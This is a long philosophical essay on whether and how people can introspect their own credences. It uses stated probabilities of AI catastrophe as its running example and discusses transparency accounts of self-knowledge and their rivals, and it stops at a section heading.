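# Knowing Your Own Credences: Introspection, Transparency and the Probability of AI Catastrophe

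## What a credence is and what it would mean to know one's own

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a proposition is true. Philosophers usually represent it by a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that the proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Jackson gives two everyday examples in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*: a credence of around 0.8 in going to the gym later today, and one of about 0.9999 in the sun's rising tomorrow. Credence is also called degree of belief, partial belief, subjective probability or simply confidence.

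Surveys, journalists and colleagues now ask people for a credence on a much harder subject, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Here, an AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills most people or permanently removes human control. Someone may well answer with a number, such as 10%. That number is a stated probability, which may not match the person's credence. Whether it does depends on how, and how precisely, people know their own degrees of confidence. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, and Tang, in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, both note that the large philosophical literature on self-knowledge contains little about this.

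### Credence, belief, chance and evidence

Full belief is all-or-nothing. A person believes a proposition, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. Jackson fully believes both that the gym visit will happen and that the sun will rise, but is much surer of the sunrise. Full belief is too coarse to capture that difference. Likewise, two people may both say they don't believe AI will cause a catastrophe when one has a credence of 0.001 and the other 0.3.

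Philosophers disagree about how full belief and credence relate. Some hold that a full belief is just a credence above some threshold. Others hold that a credence is a full belief about probability, so that a 0.5 credence in heads is the belief that heads has a probability of 0.5. Still others, as Jackson reports, reduce neither attitude to the other. The dispute matters for self-knowledge because, if credences are beliefs about probability, whatever lets people know their beliefs should also let them know their credences. Otherwise, knowing one's credences may need a separate explanation.

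A credence also differs from an estimate of objective chance, which is a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Tang illustrates the difference with a coin. Ida knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She therefore knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, yet she can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in heads. If someone asks her for the chance, she should say that it is 0 or 1 and she can't tell which, but if they ask how confident she is, she should say "fifty-fifty". A person might be in the same position about AI. They might be sure that humans either can or cannot keep control of very advanced systems, so that the chance of catastrophe is already close to 0 or close to 1, but have a credence somewhere in the middle because they don't know which.

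Evidential probability, which some authors call epistemic probability, is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. In Ida's coin case it is 0.5, the same as her credence. The two differ in another of Tang's cases. Callum, a trainee doctor, has a file of evidence about whether a patient's tumour is benign. He is too inexperienced to tell what the evidence supports, and his credence that the tumour is benign is 0.5. Siti, a senior doctor whom he trusts, has the same evidence. She announces her verdict and hurries off, but because of a loud noise Callum can't tell whether she said "very likely" or "very unlikely" to be benign. He is now fairly sure that the evidence strongly supports one answer, but he doesn't know which, and his credence stays around 0.5.

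Many people who have read the arguments about AI risk but don't feel able to judge them are in roughly Callum's position. When one of them says "20%", they could be reporting their confidence, guessing the chance of catastrophe, rating the arguments, or repeating a number from someone they respect. Only the report of confidence is a self-ascription, a judgement about one's own mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from the wording which of these the person is doing.

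### Privileged and peculiar access

People seem to know their own minds better than they know other people's, and also to know them in a different way. In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle 2011), Byrne calls the first advantage privileged access and the second peculiar access. A person has privileged access if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about anyone else's. They have peculiar access if they can find out about their own mental states in a way that they cannot use on anyone else's. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* uses "privileged access" for both.) Privileged access need not be perfect, and Winokur (2022) describes self-knowledge as systematically, though not universally, more secure.

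Neither kind of access entails the other. A man might know his own moods better than his neighbour's without any special method, simply because he spends more time around himself. Someone could also have a private but unreliable way of learning their own attitudes. A person may well be able to consult their own credences in a way nobody else can, but it would not follow that the resulting numbers are accurate.

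According to Dogramaci, Bayesians, who model rational confidence with probability theory, have traditionally held that people learn their own degrees of belief the same way they learn other people's, by inferring them from how a person is disposed to act. Jackson suggests testing this by asking people how confident they are in various claims, giving them a detailed story about how a stranger behaves, and then asking for the stranger's credences. If people ascribed credences to the stranger as readily and precisely as to themselves, that would suggest that they have no special access to their own. The test would be fairly weak, though, because it measures how willing people are to name a level of confidence without checking whether that level is right.

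Introspection, in the broad sense used here, is any way of knowing one's own mental states that cannot be used to know another person's. It need not involve feelings, or even looking inward. The philosopher Gareth Evans, for example, proposed that people learn what they believe by attending to the world. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, argued in 1926 that the degree of a belief cannot be the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because people's strongest beliefs, the things they take for granted, often come with practically no feeling. Dogramaci accepts the observation but replies that it counts only against introspection by feeling, since people might have some other special access to how confident they are.

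### Detecting a credence and forming one

Suppose a person has never thought about AI catastrophe in terms of probability, and a colleague asks for a number. The person thinks for half a minute and says "15%". Did they discover a credence they already had, or form a new one?

Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, makes this point about full belief. A person asked "Do you believe that it is raining?" can look out of the window, form a judgement, and truthfully report it. But the report doesn't show what they believed when they were asked, and they may have had no view then. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. The method reliably produces a true belief that your toes are wiggling, but it can't show whether they were wiggling a moment earlier.

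Many philosophers build the contrast between reporting a mental state and forming one into the meaning of "introspection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists a "detection condition", under which an introspective judgement picks up a mental state that already existed and would have existed without the judgement. Not everyone accepts this condition. Reading off a credence, in the sense that matters for the AI question, means meeting it, so the person must have had a certain degree of confidence before anyone asked, and the answer must report that degree because they had it. A credence formed in response to the question may be better thought out than any earlier one, but it gives no information about how confident the person was last week.

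Some cases fall awkwardly between detecting an attitude and forming one. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but if asked they would immediately say no, without needing new evidence. Gertler calls this an implicit dispositional belief and stays neutral on whether it is really a belief. Something similar could hold for confidence. A person who has never put a number on AI catastrophe may be disposed to answer "unlikely, but not crazy" immediately, and it seems fair to call that detection, or close to it. Going from that answer to "15%" looks much more like forming a credence.

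Jackson proposes collecting people's full beliefs, then their confidence in the same propositions, and then asking whether they formed the credences during the task or introspected ones they already had. The answers would be interesting, but they would themselves be introspective reports about a mental process. Jackson also notes that when people decline to give any level of confidence, it is hard to tell whether they have no credence or one that is hard to introspect.

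### What there is to find, and how finely anyone can find it

So the general problem breaks into three questions, and a person could be well placed on one and badly placed on another.

1. Is there a definite state of confidence to find?
2. If there is, does the person have access to it?
3. How fine is that access?

Dogramaci starts by observing that, for most matters outside a casino, nobody can honestly report an exact number as their degree of belief. But people can say that their confidence is fairly low in one claim, very high in another, and roughly fifty-fifty in a third. Tang agrees, and adds that even with a coin toss someone may know only that they are roughly 50% confident of heads.

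This observation leaves open where the roughness comes from. The credence may be exactly 0.13 while its owner can tell only that it is low, or there may be no fact about it more exact than "low". Jackson thinks that people do have some exact credences, mostly where the evidence itself comes in numbers, as with coins, dice and published statistics. But he doubts that any amount of thought would produce a credence of 0.648 that the neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Philosophers who accept that some credences are inexact often represent them by a range of numbers, called an imprecise credence. AI catastrophe is surely closer to the tuna case than to the dice, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

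Knowledge of one's credences can be more or less fine-grained. Someone might know only the order of their credences, for instance that they are more confident of a severe pandemic this century than of an AI catastrophe. They might also know something about the distances between them, for instance that they find the pandemic about twice as likely. Dogramaci regards this step from order to distance as the big challenge for any introspective account. Knowing which credences are larger is not enough to check by introspection that one's confidence in a die's landing even equals the sum of one's confidence in 2, in 4 and in 6. Dogramaci also cites an argument by Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg that if credences had only an order, they could not be compared between people. It would then make no sense to say that a researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance is more worried about AI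 than one who gives it 10%, or to average the two figures.

### Four signs of a good report

No instrument measures credences the way a thermometer measures temperature, so anyone who wants to know whether a stated probability accurately reports a person's credence has to rely on indirect signs. In *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, Wallsten and Budescu (1983) argued that the usual procedures for getting people to state probabilities are instances of the general methods psychologists use to scale any psychological variable, and that measurement theory can therefore be used to evaluate them. Four signs are especially useful: stability on repetition, agreement across question formats, coherence, and fit with behaviour.

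One test of a reported credence is whether it is stable. If someone says 5% and a month later, having learned nothing new about AI, says 25%, then either their confidence drifted for no reason or at least one answer reported it poorly. This is why *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes and over time* treats reliability as a necessary condition for validity, and says researchers had paid it little attention. But reliability isn't sufficient, because people remember their earlier answers and also shape themselves to fit them, especially if they gave them in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Victoria McGeer's comparison of self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going, which is good partly because the driver can steer it there. Someone known as a "10% person" may keep saying 10% for years without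 ever checking how confident they are.

A person can express the same confidence as a percentage, as betting odds, as a slice of a pie diagram or as a point on a scale of words. If the answers differ widely, the format is affecting them. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* (1996) compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales in two sets of data and found high correlations between them, so the answers were evidently not artefacts of a single scale. But a high correlation means only that people who come out high on one scale tend to come out high on the other, which can be true even if everybody's percentages are twice what they should be. The paper also found the rating scales just as reliable as the probability scale, so the hundred-point scale's finer gradations did not improve reliability, and a difference between 12% and 14% may not mean much.

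**Coherence.** Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, a person's probability for an AI catastrophe before 2050 should not exceed their probability for one before 2100, because any catastrophe before 2050 is also one before 2100. When stated probabilities break such a rule, the fault may lie in the credences rather than the reporting. Jackson and Dogramaci both stress that real people's credences are incoherent in places (full coherence would take logical omniscience), and an accurate report of incoherent credences will be incoherent too. Coherent answers are even weaker evidence of accurate reporting, since anyone who has said 10% for catastrophe can subtract from 100 and say 90% for no catastrophe.

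**Fit with behaviour.** Philosophers have long connected credences with bets. On the simplest version, a person's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 if they would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Jackson treats betting as a useful but imperfect guide, and cites well-known counterexamples. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all things, and so has no inclination to bet. Meacham and Weisberg point to people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

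These difficulties are worse for AI catastrophe, because nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. The remaining evidence, such as career choices, savings and donations, depends on what a person wants as well as on how likely they think the catastrophe is. A researcher might work on AI safety because they have a credence of 0.5, because they have a credence of 0.02 and a strong sense of duty, or just because they like the problems. Behaviour can reveal a large mismatch, for instance when someone says 90% but plans for retirement exactly as before, though even then a critic would have to rule out habit and the lack of anything better to do. It can hardly distinguish 5% from 15%. A similar problem arises for reports of conscious experience. Mckilliam (2025) warns that a casual appeal to checking introspection against behaviour does not answer sceptics who doubt that anyone can detect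 introspective errors in the first place.

All four signs could also appear when someone forms a number on the spot. Suppose a person works out 15% during an interview, remembers it, converts it correctly into odds, keeps their other answers consistent with it, and from then on donates accordingly. Their report would pass every check, even though they had not detected an existing credence. To show detection, a researcher needs to compare the answer with evidence from before the question, such as old messages, earlier decisions or forecasts on related topics.

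## Philosophical arguments: learning what one believes by considering the world

A person who wants to know whether they believe that AI will cause a catastrophe will probably think about AI, not about themselves. They will consider how capable the systems are becoming, who controls them and what could go wrong. Gareth Evans based an account of self-knowledge on this kind of observation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), also using a one-off catastrophe as his example. He wrote that to answer the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", he must attend to the same outward facts as he would to answer whether there will be one. In general, people can find out whether they believe something by doing whatever they would normally do to find out whether it is true. Evans thought that anyone who does this necessarily learns something about their own mind, and that a sceptic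 has no room to doubt it.

Philosophers now call this the transparency method. A person answers the question "Do I believe that p?", where p is any proposition, by answering the question "Is it the case that p?". The metaphor is of looking through the belief to what it is about. *Thinking Through Transparency*, Andreotta and Winokur's introduction to a 2025 volume of new papers on the subject, traces the term to a 1969 book by Roy Edgley.

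Evans's "must" is too strong. As Gertler points out, someone might remember sincerely telling a friend this morning that a world war was coming, and conclude from the memory that they believe it. Quassim Cassam, in his chapter of the Andreotta and Winokur volume, reads Evans as describing only one of several ways to gain self-knowledge. It is still worth testing whether people usually learn what they believe in the way Evans describes, and whether this explains why they know their own beliefs better than other people's.

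The example is also less clear than it looks. In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett compares it with a stranger asking, "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" You think about the route only because the stranger wants directions. If they were just curious about your knowledge of the city, you could say yes without thinking about the route. Likewise, the friend who asks Evans about a world war probably wants to discuss the war. A colleague who asks over lunch whether you think AI will kill everyone probably wants to talk about AI, whereas a survey researcher who uses the same words wants to know what you believe, though people may well answer both in the same way.

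### Moran: making up one's mind

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains transparency by the control people have over what they believe. He distinguishes theoretical questions, which a person answers by discovering something, from deliberative questions, which they answer by deciding. Edward Mark illustrates the distinction in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. A guest at a dinner party who wonders what they will have for dinner has to find out what the host is cooking. Someone looking at the menu of a favourite restaurant can ask the same thing in the same words, but they only have to choose.

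1. "Do I believe that there will be a third world war?" looks like a theoretical question about a particular person's psychology.
2. A rational person can treat it as the deliberative question of what to believe about the war.
3. What to believe depends on whether the war is coming, so they consider the reasons for and against.
4. The conclusion they reach is their belief, so they can report it without having observed themselves.

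Moran saw that the last step needs a defence, one that explains what right people have to treat reasons for expecting rain as relevant to a psychological fact about themselves. His answer, which Neta quotes and criticises in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, is that people have this right if they may assume that their reflection on the reasons determines what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moran argues that they may, because nobody could think rationally without assuming it. Neta finds it plausible that people are entitled to this assumption but objects that Moran doesn't explain where the entitlement comes from. The entitlement might be stronger for some people than for others, and stronger on some topics. It would probably be fairly weak on AI catastrophe, since fear and the opinions of friends can keep a belief in place whatever a person concludes from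 the arguments.

Moran's account also fits some cases much better than others. Byrne, in his symposium with Boyle, objects that people have often made up their minds already. He knows that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, not because he has just weighed the evidence. Cassam similarly complains that theories like Moran's replace an easy question with a hard one, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans* agrees. Someone who has expected an AI catastrophe for years can say so immediately, but could take months to work out whether they *ought* to expect one.

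### Byrne: following a rule

Byrne drops the deliberation and keeps the outward look. On his account, people learn their beliefs by following this rule:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

Byrne's rule has the same form as everyday rules for forming beliefs, such as "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". A person who follows Byrne's rule recognises that it is raining and infers "I believe that it is raining", moving from a premise about the weather to a conclusion about themselves.

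The inference looks hopeless, since plenty of things are true that nobody believes. But it has an unusual property, which takes only a few lines to prove:

1. Suppose that someone infers "I believe that p" from the premise p.
2. Nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise.
3. So this person believes that p.
4. So their conclusion, "I believe that p", is true.

Inferring "I believe that p" from p leads to a true conclusion even if p is false or the person has no good reason to believe it. In an example Byrne takes from André Gallois, a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller told him so. The belief is false and baseless, but if he infers from it that he believes he will meet a beautiful stranger, he is right. Byrne therefore calls the inference strongly self-verifying. He contrasts it with inferring "I *know* that p" from p,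 which leads to a true conclusion only when the person knows that p. He admits a tiny gap, since inference takes time and the belief could in theory disappear before the person reaches the conclusion.

If people do follow this rule, that explains both features of self-knowledge. They have privileged access because the inference practically guarantees a true conclusion, and nothing comparable does so for beliefs about other people. They have peculiar access because the inference works only in one's own case. If Byrne inferred from the fact that it is raining that André believes it is raining, he would often be wrong. The account is also economical, because it requires only the ability to reason, which people must have anyway. Byrne thinks this explains why there seem to be no people who reason normally but can learn their own beliefs only by watching their behaviour.

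Cristina Borgoni and Manolo Pinedo challenge the point about André in the Andreotta and Winokur volume, arguing that people who are close enough to share most of their outlook can sometimes tell what the other thinks by considering the world. That sounds right for an old couple, or for two people who have worked on AI risk in the same office for years. But this method works only as far as the two people agree, whereas one automatically agrees with oneself.

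More seriously, the guarantee covers only the answer "yes". Byrne notes in a footnote that a person who asks whether p may have to answer "I don't know", although the answer to "Do I believe that p?" is then a plain "no". The rule does not apply to that case. Many people asked about AI catastrophe are in this position, and whether a similar rule could reveal how confident they are is a separate problem.

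### Whether the inference is a bad one

Barnett argues that the fact that it will rain is poor evidence that you believe it will rain, unless you know so much about the weather that you could hardly fail to know it. Boyle (2011), in *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, thinks this kind of difficulty defeats every account on which people infer their beliefs from facts about the world. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he calls the inference "mad". If I ask myself what shows that I believe there will be a war, "there will be a war" is no answer. Starting from the premise "I have concluded that there will be a war" doesn't help either. That premise would be good evidence, but anyone who has it already knows what they believe, so the account becomes circular.

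Byrne replies that the rule describes what people already do, so we should assume that it gives them knowledge unless we have a compelling reason to think otherwise. He adds that beliefs formed this way are safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Barnett grants that this reply has some merit. Suppose that a broken barometer, which you have every reason to trust, reads "low". You don't know that the pressure is low, even if it is. One explanation is that the reading has no reliable connection with the pressure. Another is that *inferring* the pressure from this reading is unreliable. Byrne can accept the second explanation, because inferring "I believe that p" from p is extremely reliable even when p has no connection with anyone's beliefs.

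Barnett's stronger objection concerns suppositions. If a working barometer's reading "low" is a good reason to think that the pressure is low, then you can also suppose that it reads "low" and conclude, under that supposition, that the pressure is low. But if you suppose that the number of stars is even, you can't conclude that you believe it is even. If you could, you could accept "If p, then I believe that p" for every proposition, including "If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, then I believe that it is", and you would have to think yourself omniscient. Byrne's answer is that his rule may have a restriction like one in the logic of necessity, where you can move from p to "necessarily p" once you have proved p, but not when you have merely supposed it. Barnett doubts that the logicians' rule is a good model for ordinary reasoning.

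Barnett also argues that confidence in a good reason supports similar confidence in what it is a reason for. If rain is a good reason to expect that the tennis match will be cancelled, then someone who is pretty sure of rain can be pretty sure of the cancellation. But someone who is only pretty sure of rain can't conclude that they probably *believe* it will rain. Barnett says they presumably know that they don't. This depends on how sure a person has to be to count as believing, which is controversial, but the argument also works with a lower number. Someone who is 40% confident of an AI catastrophe can be certain that they don't believe in one, rather than 40% confident that they do.

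Jordi Fernández's version of transparency avoids the "mad" inference from p. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, seeing snow fall is a basis for believing that it is snowing and, separately, for believing that one believes it. But this makes self-knowledge depend on a regular connection between a person's grounds and what they end up believing. The connection is tight for someone looking at snow but much looser for someone reading arguments about AI, since people who have read the same arguments regularly come to opposite views.

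The objection about evidence may not matter much to someone who only wants to report their beliefs correctly, since Byrne's proof that the conclusion is true still holds. The problem with degrees of confidence is harder to set aside, because the AI question is usually about how confident someone is.

### Whether considering the question creates the belief

Gertler uses her comparison with wiggling toes to object to Byrne's rule, on the grounds that a person may not have held the belief when asked about it. She argues that a good theory of privileged access should also explain why people who wonder whether they believe something, and don't, usually avoid saying that they do. Byrne's rule can't explain this, because its first step may give them the belief they lacked.

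According to Vidal's *El autoconocimiento de las creencias* (2019), Byrne replies in his 2018 book by distinguishing following the rule from deliberating. Someone who already consciously believes that there will be no world war can infer, without looking at any evidence, that they believe it. If they later reopen the question and change their mind, they can follow the rule again to learn their new belief. Both times, they are right about what they believe at the time.

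This answer works well for Obama's birthplace, but less well when a person can't tell whether they are recalling an old conclusion or reaching a new one. They could try not to draw new conclusions, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that would require knowing which conclusions they had already drawn, which is what they were trying to find out.

Gertler considers a compromise on which the person may think about p but may use only evidence they already have. She compares this to being asked, in a restaurant with a mirrored wall, whether you can see in the mirror who is at the table behind you. You must keep looking forward, because turning round would spoil the test. In the same way, a person who wants to know what they already thought about AI must not look up the latest news first. Gertler concludes that this is really an inward look, however much the person thinks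 about AI while doing it. A defender of transparency could accept this and say that "outward" was never meant so literally. But the compromise still doesn't solve the problem of timing, since a person can reach a new conclusion from evidence they already have.

Winokur's chapter in the Andreotta and Winokur volume discusses people who ascribe beliefs to themselves by recalling facts about the world. He argues that they have a warrant for doing so, but that this warrant gives them no empirical assurance that the method is reliable.

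### Beliefs that the method misses

Moran himself discusses a case in which the transparency method fails to reveal a belief. A patient in psychoanalysis accepts her analyst's interpretation that she unconsciously believes, for example, that her brother betrayed her. She will say "I believe that he betrayed me". But if someone asks whether he did betray her, at first she will not say that he did. Considering the facts would give her the wrong answer about what she believes. She knows of her belief as her analyst does, from the evidence of her behaviour.

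Moran calls this alienated self-knowledge. The patient is aware of the belief as a fact about herself but doesn't see the world as someone with that belief sees it. He thinks that rational people should be able to report their beliefs by considering the facts. Casey Doyle's chapter in the Andreotta and Winokur volume argues that the difference is important, where earlier writers had mostly relied on intuition. But calling the patient alienated also means admitting that the method cannot reach some real beliefs.

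Vidal uses a case from Christopher Peacocke that is worse for Byrne, because the method gives a positive answer that is wrong. A professor considers the evidence and judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign students are as good as domestic ones. The professor sincerely says "I believe that foreign students are as good", yet consistently favours domestic students in recommendations. In Vidal's view, the professor unconsciously believes that foreign students are worse. Because this belief doesn't respond to reasoning, it prevents the judgement from becoming a belief. The professor follows the rule as well as anyone could and ends up with a false belief about their own beliefs.

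If this is right, Byrne's proof fails at the second line, because people can reason from something they have judged true without believing it. Several philosophers would disagree. Annalisa Coliva and Akeel Bilgrami distinguish beliefs that are commitments, which a person takes on by deliberating, from beliefs that are mere dispositions. On their view, the professor has a commitment to the students' being equal and also a contrary disposition. In his chapter of the Andreotta and Winokur volume, Andreotta defends the thesis that a conscious judgement always produces a conscious belief, and uses it to account for people who judge one thing and act as if they believed another. Vidal answers that a belief is a lasting state that shapes a person's thought and conduct at every level, and the professor's conduct hasn't changed.

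The disagreement is partly about what to call a belief, and Mark's position in the Blog of the APA seems sensible. He thinks transparency can explain how people know their beliefs understood as commitments, but "fails outright" for beliefs understood as dispositions. A person can use it to find out where they stand on AI catastrophe after considering the arguments, but not whether they will behave accordingly.

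### Boyle: an awareness that was already there

Matthew Boyle agrees with Evans that people come to know their beliefs by attending to the world, but he thinks Byrne and Moran both wrongly assume that a person first holds a belief and then needs some way to learn that they hold it. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it from his 2019 and 2024 work, nobody could deliberate about whether a war is coming without some awareness of whether they are treating the war as settled or as a hypothesis to examine. A person who consciously believes that a war is coming is therefore already tacitly aware of believing it. This awareness is part of seeing the world as a believer does, rather than a second belief about the first. When the person reflects, they make the awareness explicit and can say "I believe that there will be a war".

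This removes the bad inference, because the person was never reasoning from the war to their own mind. It also handles timing better than Moran's account, at least for conscious beliefs, since reflection makes explicit something that was there before the question. But Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, notices that two of Boyle's claims fit together awkwardly. Boyle holds that self-awareness is part of the nature of human minds, not a faculty added to the mentality people share with other creatures, yet he treats the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. People can presumably exercise that capacity well or badly. Someone could be tacitly aware of regarding AI catastrophe as a live possibility and still go wrong when they try to say how likely they think it is.

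### Three rival theories

Transparency theories have competitors, but a person can accept more than one theory. In his chapter in the Andreotta and Winokur volume, Martin Fricke examines which of the competitors could be combined with transparency.

The oldest alternative to transparency is that people have an inner sense. David Armstrong, its best-known modern defender, described introspection as a self-scanning process in which a mechanism takes a person's mental states as input and produces beliefs about them as output. If such a scanner exists and works well, people can detect beliefs they already had, which transparency theorists struggle to explain. But the link between a state and the belief about it is an ordinary causal one, so it can fail. Armstrong allowed that one person's scanner might in principle be linked to another person's mind. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if self-knowledge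 worked like eyesight, a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind", just as a rational person can be blind, and he thought this impossible. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational person must have self-knowledge, they might still get it through an inner sense. Byrne objects instead that a scanner is an unnecessary extra mechanism if ordinary reasoning can produce self-knowledge.

Shoemaker's own theory is constitutivism. It holds that when a rational person who has the concept of belief believes that it is raining, part of having that belief is believing that one has it, so there is no separate step of detecting it. He argued that no rational person is self-blind, because self-blind people would calmly judge things like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", couldn't tell others what they believed and so couldn't cooperate with them, and would watch themselves take aspirin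 without realising that they were in pain. Daniel Stoljar's *The Introspection Principle* (2026) develops a related theory, on which part of being rational is following a principle that takes one from being in a conscious state to believing that one is in it. He counts a belief as conscious when its owner attends to what the belief is about, which would explain why Evans's method works. The usual objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that these theories need an idea of rationality so demanding that it may not fit actual people.

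Peter Carruthers denies that people have a special faculty for knowing their own minds. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that they use the same "mindreading" system on themselves as on others, and suggests that it evolved for dealing with other people and that humans only later turned it on themselves. People use this system to interpret sensory information in the light of their circumstances. In one's own case that information includes mental images and inner speech as well as behaviour, so people have more evidence about themselves than about others, but they can still misinterpret it without noticing, as experiments on confabulation suggest. Critics reply that someone who has to work out their own beliefs this way is as alienated from them as Moran's patient. Léa Salje's *Saying What One Thinks* (2025) applies the idea of self-interpretation more narrowly, to people trying to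 put a thought into words. She argues that some thoughts first occur in a form that their owner can't properly grasp, and that in interpreting such a thought the person creates a new one with a definite content, through which they come to understand the original. A person who turns a vague unease about AI into the sentence "There is a real chance that this ends badly" may be interpreting a thought in this way.

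## Test cases: does the same method reveal how confident one is?

To find out whether they believe an AI catastrophe is coming, a person can ask themselves whether one is coming. They might answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", but none of these answers gives a degree of confidence. To find out how confident they are by considering the world, they need a question about the world whose answers come in degrees.

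Tang changes the original question, "Is it true?", to "How likely is it that p?" He considers letting people answer the original question with probabilities, but "The probability is 0.99" isn't strictly an answer to it, since it leaves open whether p is true. If the transparency method works for credences, a person who judges that rain is 80% likely can conclude that they are 80% confident of rain. The method doesn't require an exact number, since someone who judges that rain is quite likely can conclude that they are quite confident of it.

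Asking "How likely is rain?" instead of "How confident am I of rain?" helps only if the first question is about the world. If "rain is 80% likely" just means "I am 80% confident of rain", the two questions are the same. Tang therefore needs a kind of probability that isn't itself anyone's confidence, and he tries relative frequency, objective chance and evidential probability.

For each of them, Tang describes someone who knows how confident they are but would get a different answer, or none, by considering how likely the thing is. That person must know their credence in some other way. Defenders of transparency already make an exception for people like Moran's patient, who has repressed the belief that someone betrayed her. Tang accepts such exceptions, but only where an alienated or irrational belief has damaged the person's ability to know their own mind. He doesn't extend them to ordinary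 lapses from perfect rationality, because the theory is supposed to explain how ordinary people know what they think.

### Frequencies and chances

The relative frequency of an event is how often it happens among similar cases, such as the share of a coin's tosses that land heads. Tang imagines that Ida is 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang, and knows that she is. Because the universe began only once, Ida might think it makes no sense to ask for a frequency, or she might say that it is 1 if the Big Bang happened and 0 if it didn't. She couldn't learn from either answer that she is 80% confident.

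A defender could look for a wider group, such as well-supported theories in physics, and ask how often they turn out to be right. But the Big Bang theory also belongs to other groups, such as all scientific theories and theories about the distant past, and these may have very different success rates. If Ida picked the group whose rate seemed right to her, she would be using her confidence to find the frequency, when she was supposed to do the opposite.

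Objective chance avoids this problem, since a one-off event can have a chance between 0 and 1. But people often don't know what the chance is. Ida knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, so she knows that the chance of heads is 0 or 1. She also knows that she is 50% confident of heads. Her beliefs are rational and she knows what they are, so the case counts against the method.

Ida could get the right number by taking an average of the two possible chances, weighted by how confident she is of each:

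0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

But the weights are themselves credences, so she would have to know how confident she is that the coin has two heads before she could work out how confident she is that it will land heads.

Tang's other example is about relying on someone else's word. Jack has no idea whether a claim is true or what its chance is. Sue, whom he knows to be right 60% of the time, asserts it and says nothing more. Jack reasonably becomes 60% confident that it is true, but if you ask him for its chance, he should say he doesn't know. Perhaps 60% of the things Sue asserts have a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0. She would then be right 60% of the time without ever asserting anything with a chance of 0.6.

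Tang raises another problem about the past but doesn't press it. David Lewis and some other philosophers hold that the chance of a past event is always 0 or 1, yet people can be 50% confident that yesterday's coin toss landed heads. Tang grants that most people may have a looser idea of chance, and that even philosophers may use this looser idea without noticing, much as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules.

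### Evidential probability

Evidential probability accounts for all the cases so far. On Ida's evidence, the Big Bang theory could be 80% probable and heads 50% probable, and on Jack's evidence, Sue's claim is 60% probable. They could even have become that confident by judging how strongly their evidence supports each claim.

Tang thinks a defender of this version can answer the objection that it looks inward after all. The objection is that people count something as evidence only if they believe it, so perhaps they must first find out what they believe. But someone who infers from the rain that the streets are wet is thinking about the rain, even though they rely on a belief about it. Similarly, they can cite a dark sky as evidence of rain without thinking about their belief that the sky is dark.

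He thinks forgotten evidence is a more serious problem. Say you were 50% confident of a claim until a fairly reliable person told you it was true, which made you 80% confident. You have since forgotten why you believe it, and your confidence has slipped to 70%, though you have learned nothing new. If you ask how strongly your evidence supports the claim, you won't find anything that supports it to 70%, yet you are still 70% confident and can know that you are.

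You might judge your confidence by how clear your memory of the claim seems. Tang agrees that this could work, but it means examining your own memory, which goes against the spirit of transparency. It also wouldn't help to infer from your continued confidence that you must once have had good evidence, since that starts from the credence you were trying to find.

Mathematics causes a different problem. Ida is fairly confident that a complicated mathematical statement is true, but she has no proof. On the usual understanding, mathematical truths have an evidential probability of 1 and falsehoods have 0, whatever the evidence. Ida knows this, so she judges that the probability is either 1 or 0. She can't say which, but she still knows that she is fairly confident.

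Callum, the trainee doctor who stays about 50% confident that a tumour is benign, has the same difficulty, because he knows that the evidence strongly supports one answer but not which one. Tang denies that the senior doctor's half-heard verdict is new evidence that makes the total evidence support both answers equally. If the patient's file strongly supports "benign", it still does after Callum learns that the senior doctor thinks "benign" is either very likely or very unlikely.

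Tang mentions a weaker principle, adapted from Nico Silins, that avoids some of these cases. It holds that *when* a person judges something to be x% likely, the judgement justifies them in believing that they are x% confident of it. Ida doesn't judge the chance of heads to be 0, and she doesn't judge it to be 1, so the principle doesn't justify her in a false belief about her confidence. But it can't explain how she knows that she is 50% confident either, and the same problem arises very often outside casinos, where people are unsure of the relevant probability.

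Tang argues that if people need something else, perhaps an inner sense, to know their credences, then transparency theorists should explain why people don't also use it to know their full beliefs. That seems a fair demand, since being sure of rain and being fairly confident of rain look like closely related states. Tang doesn't conclude that transparency about full belief is false.

### Dogramaci: from "probably" to a credence

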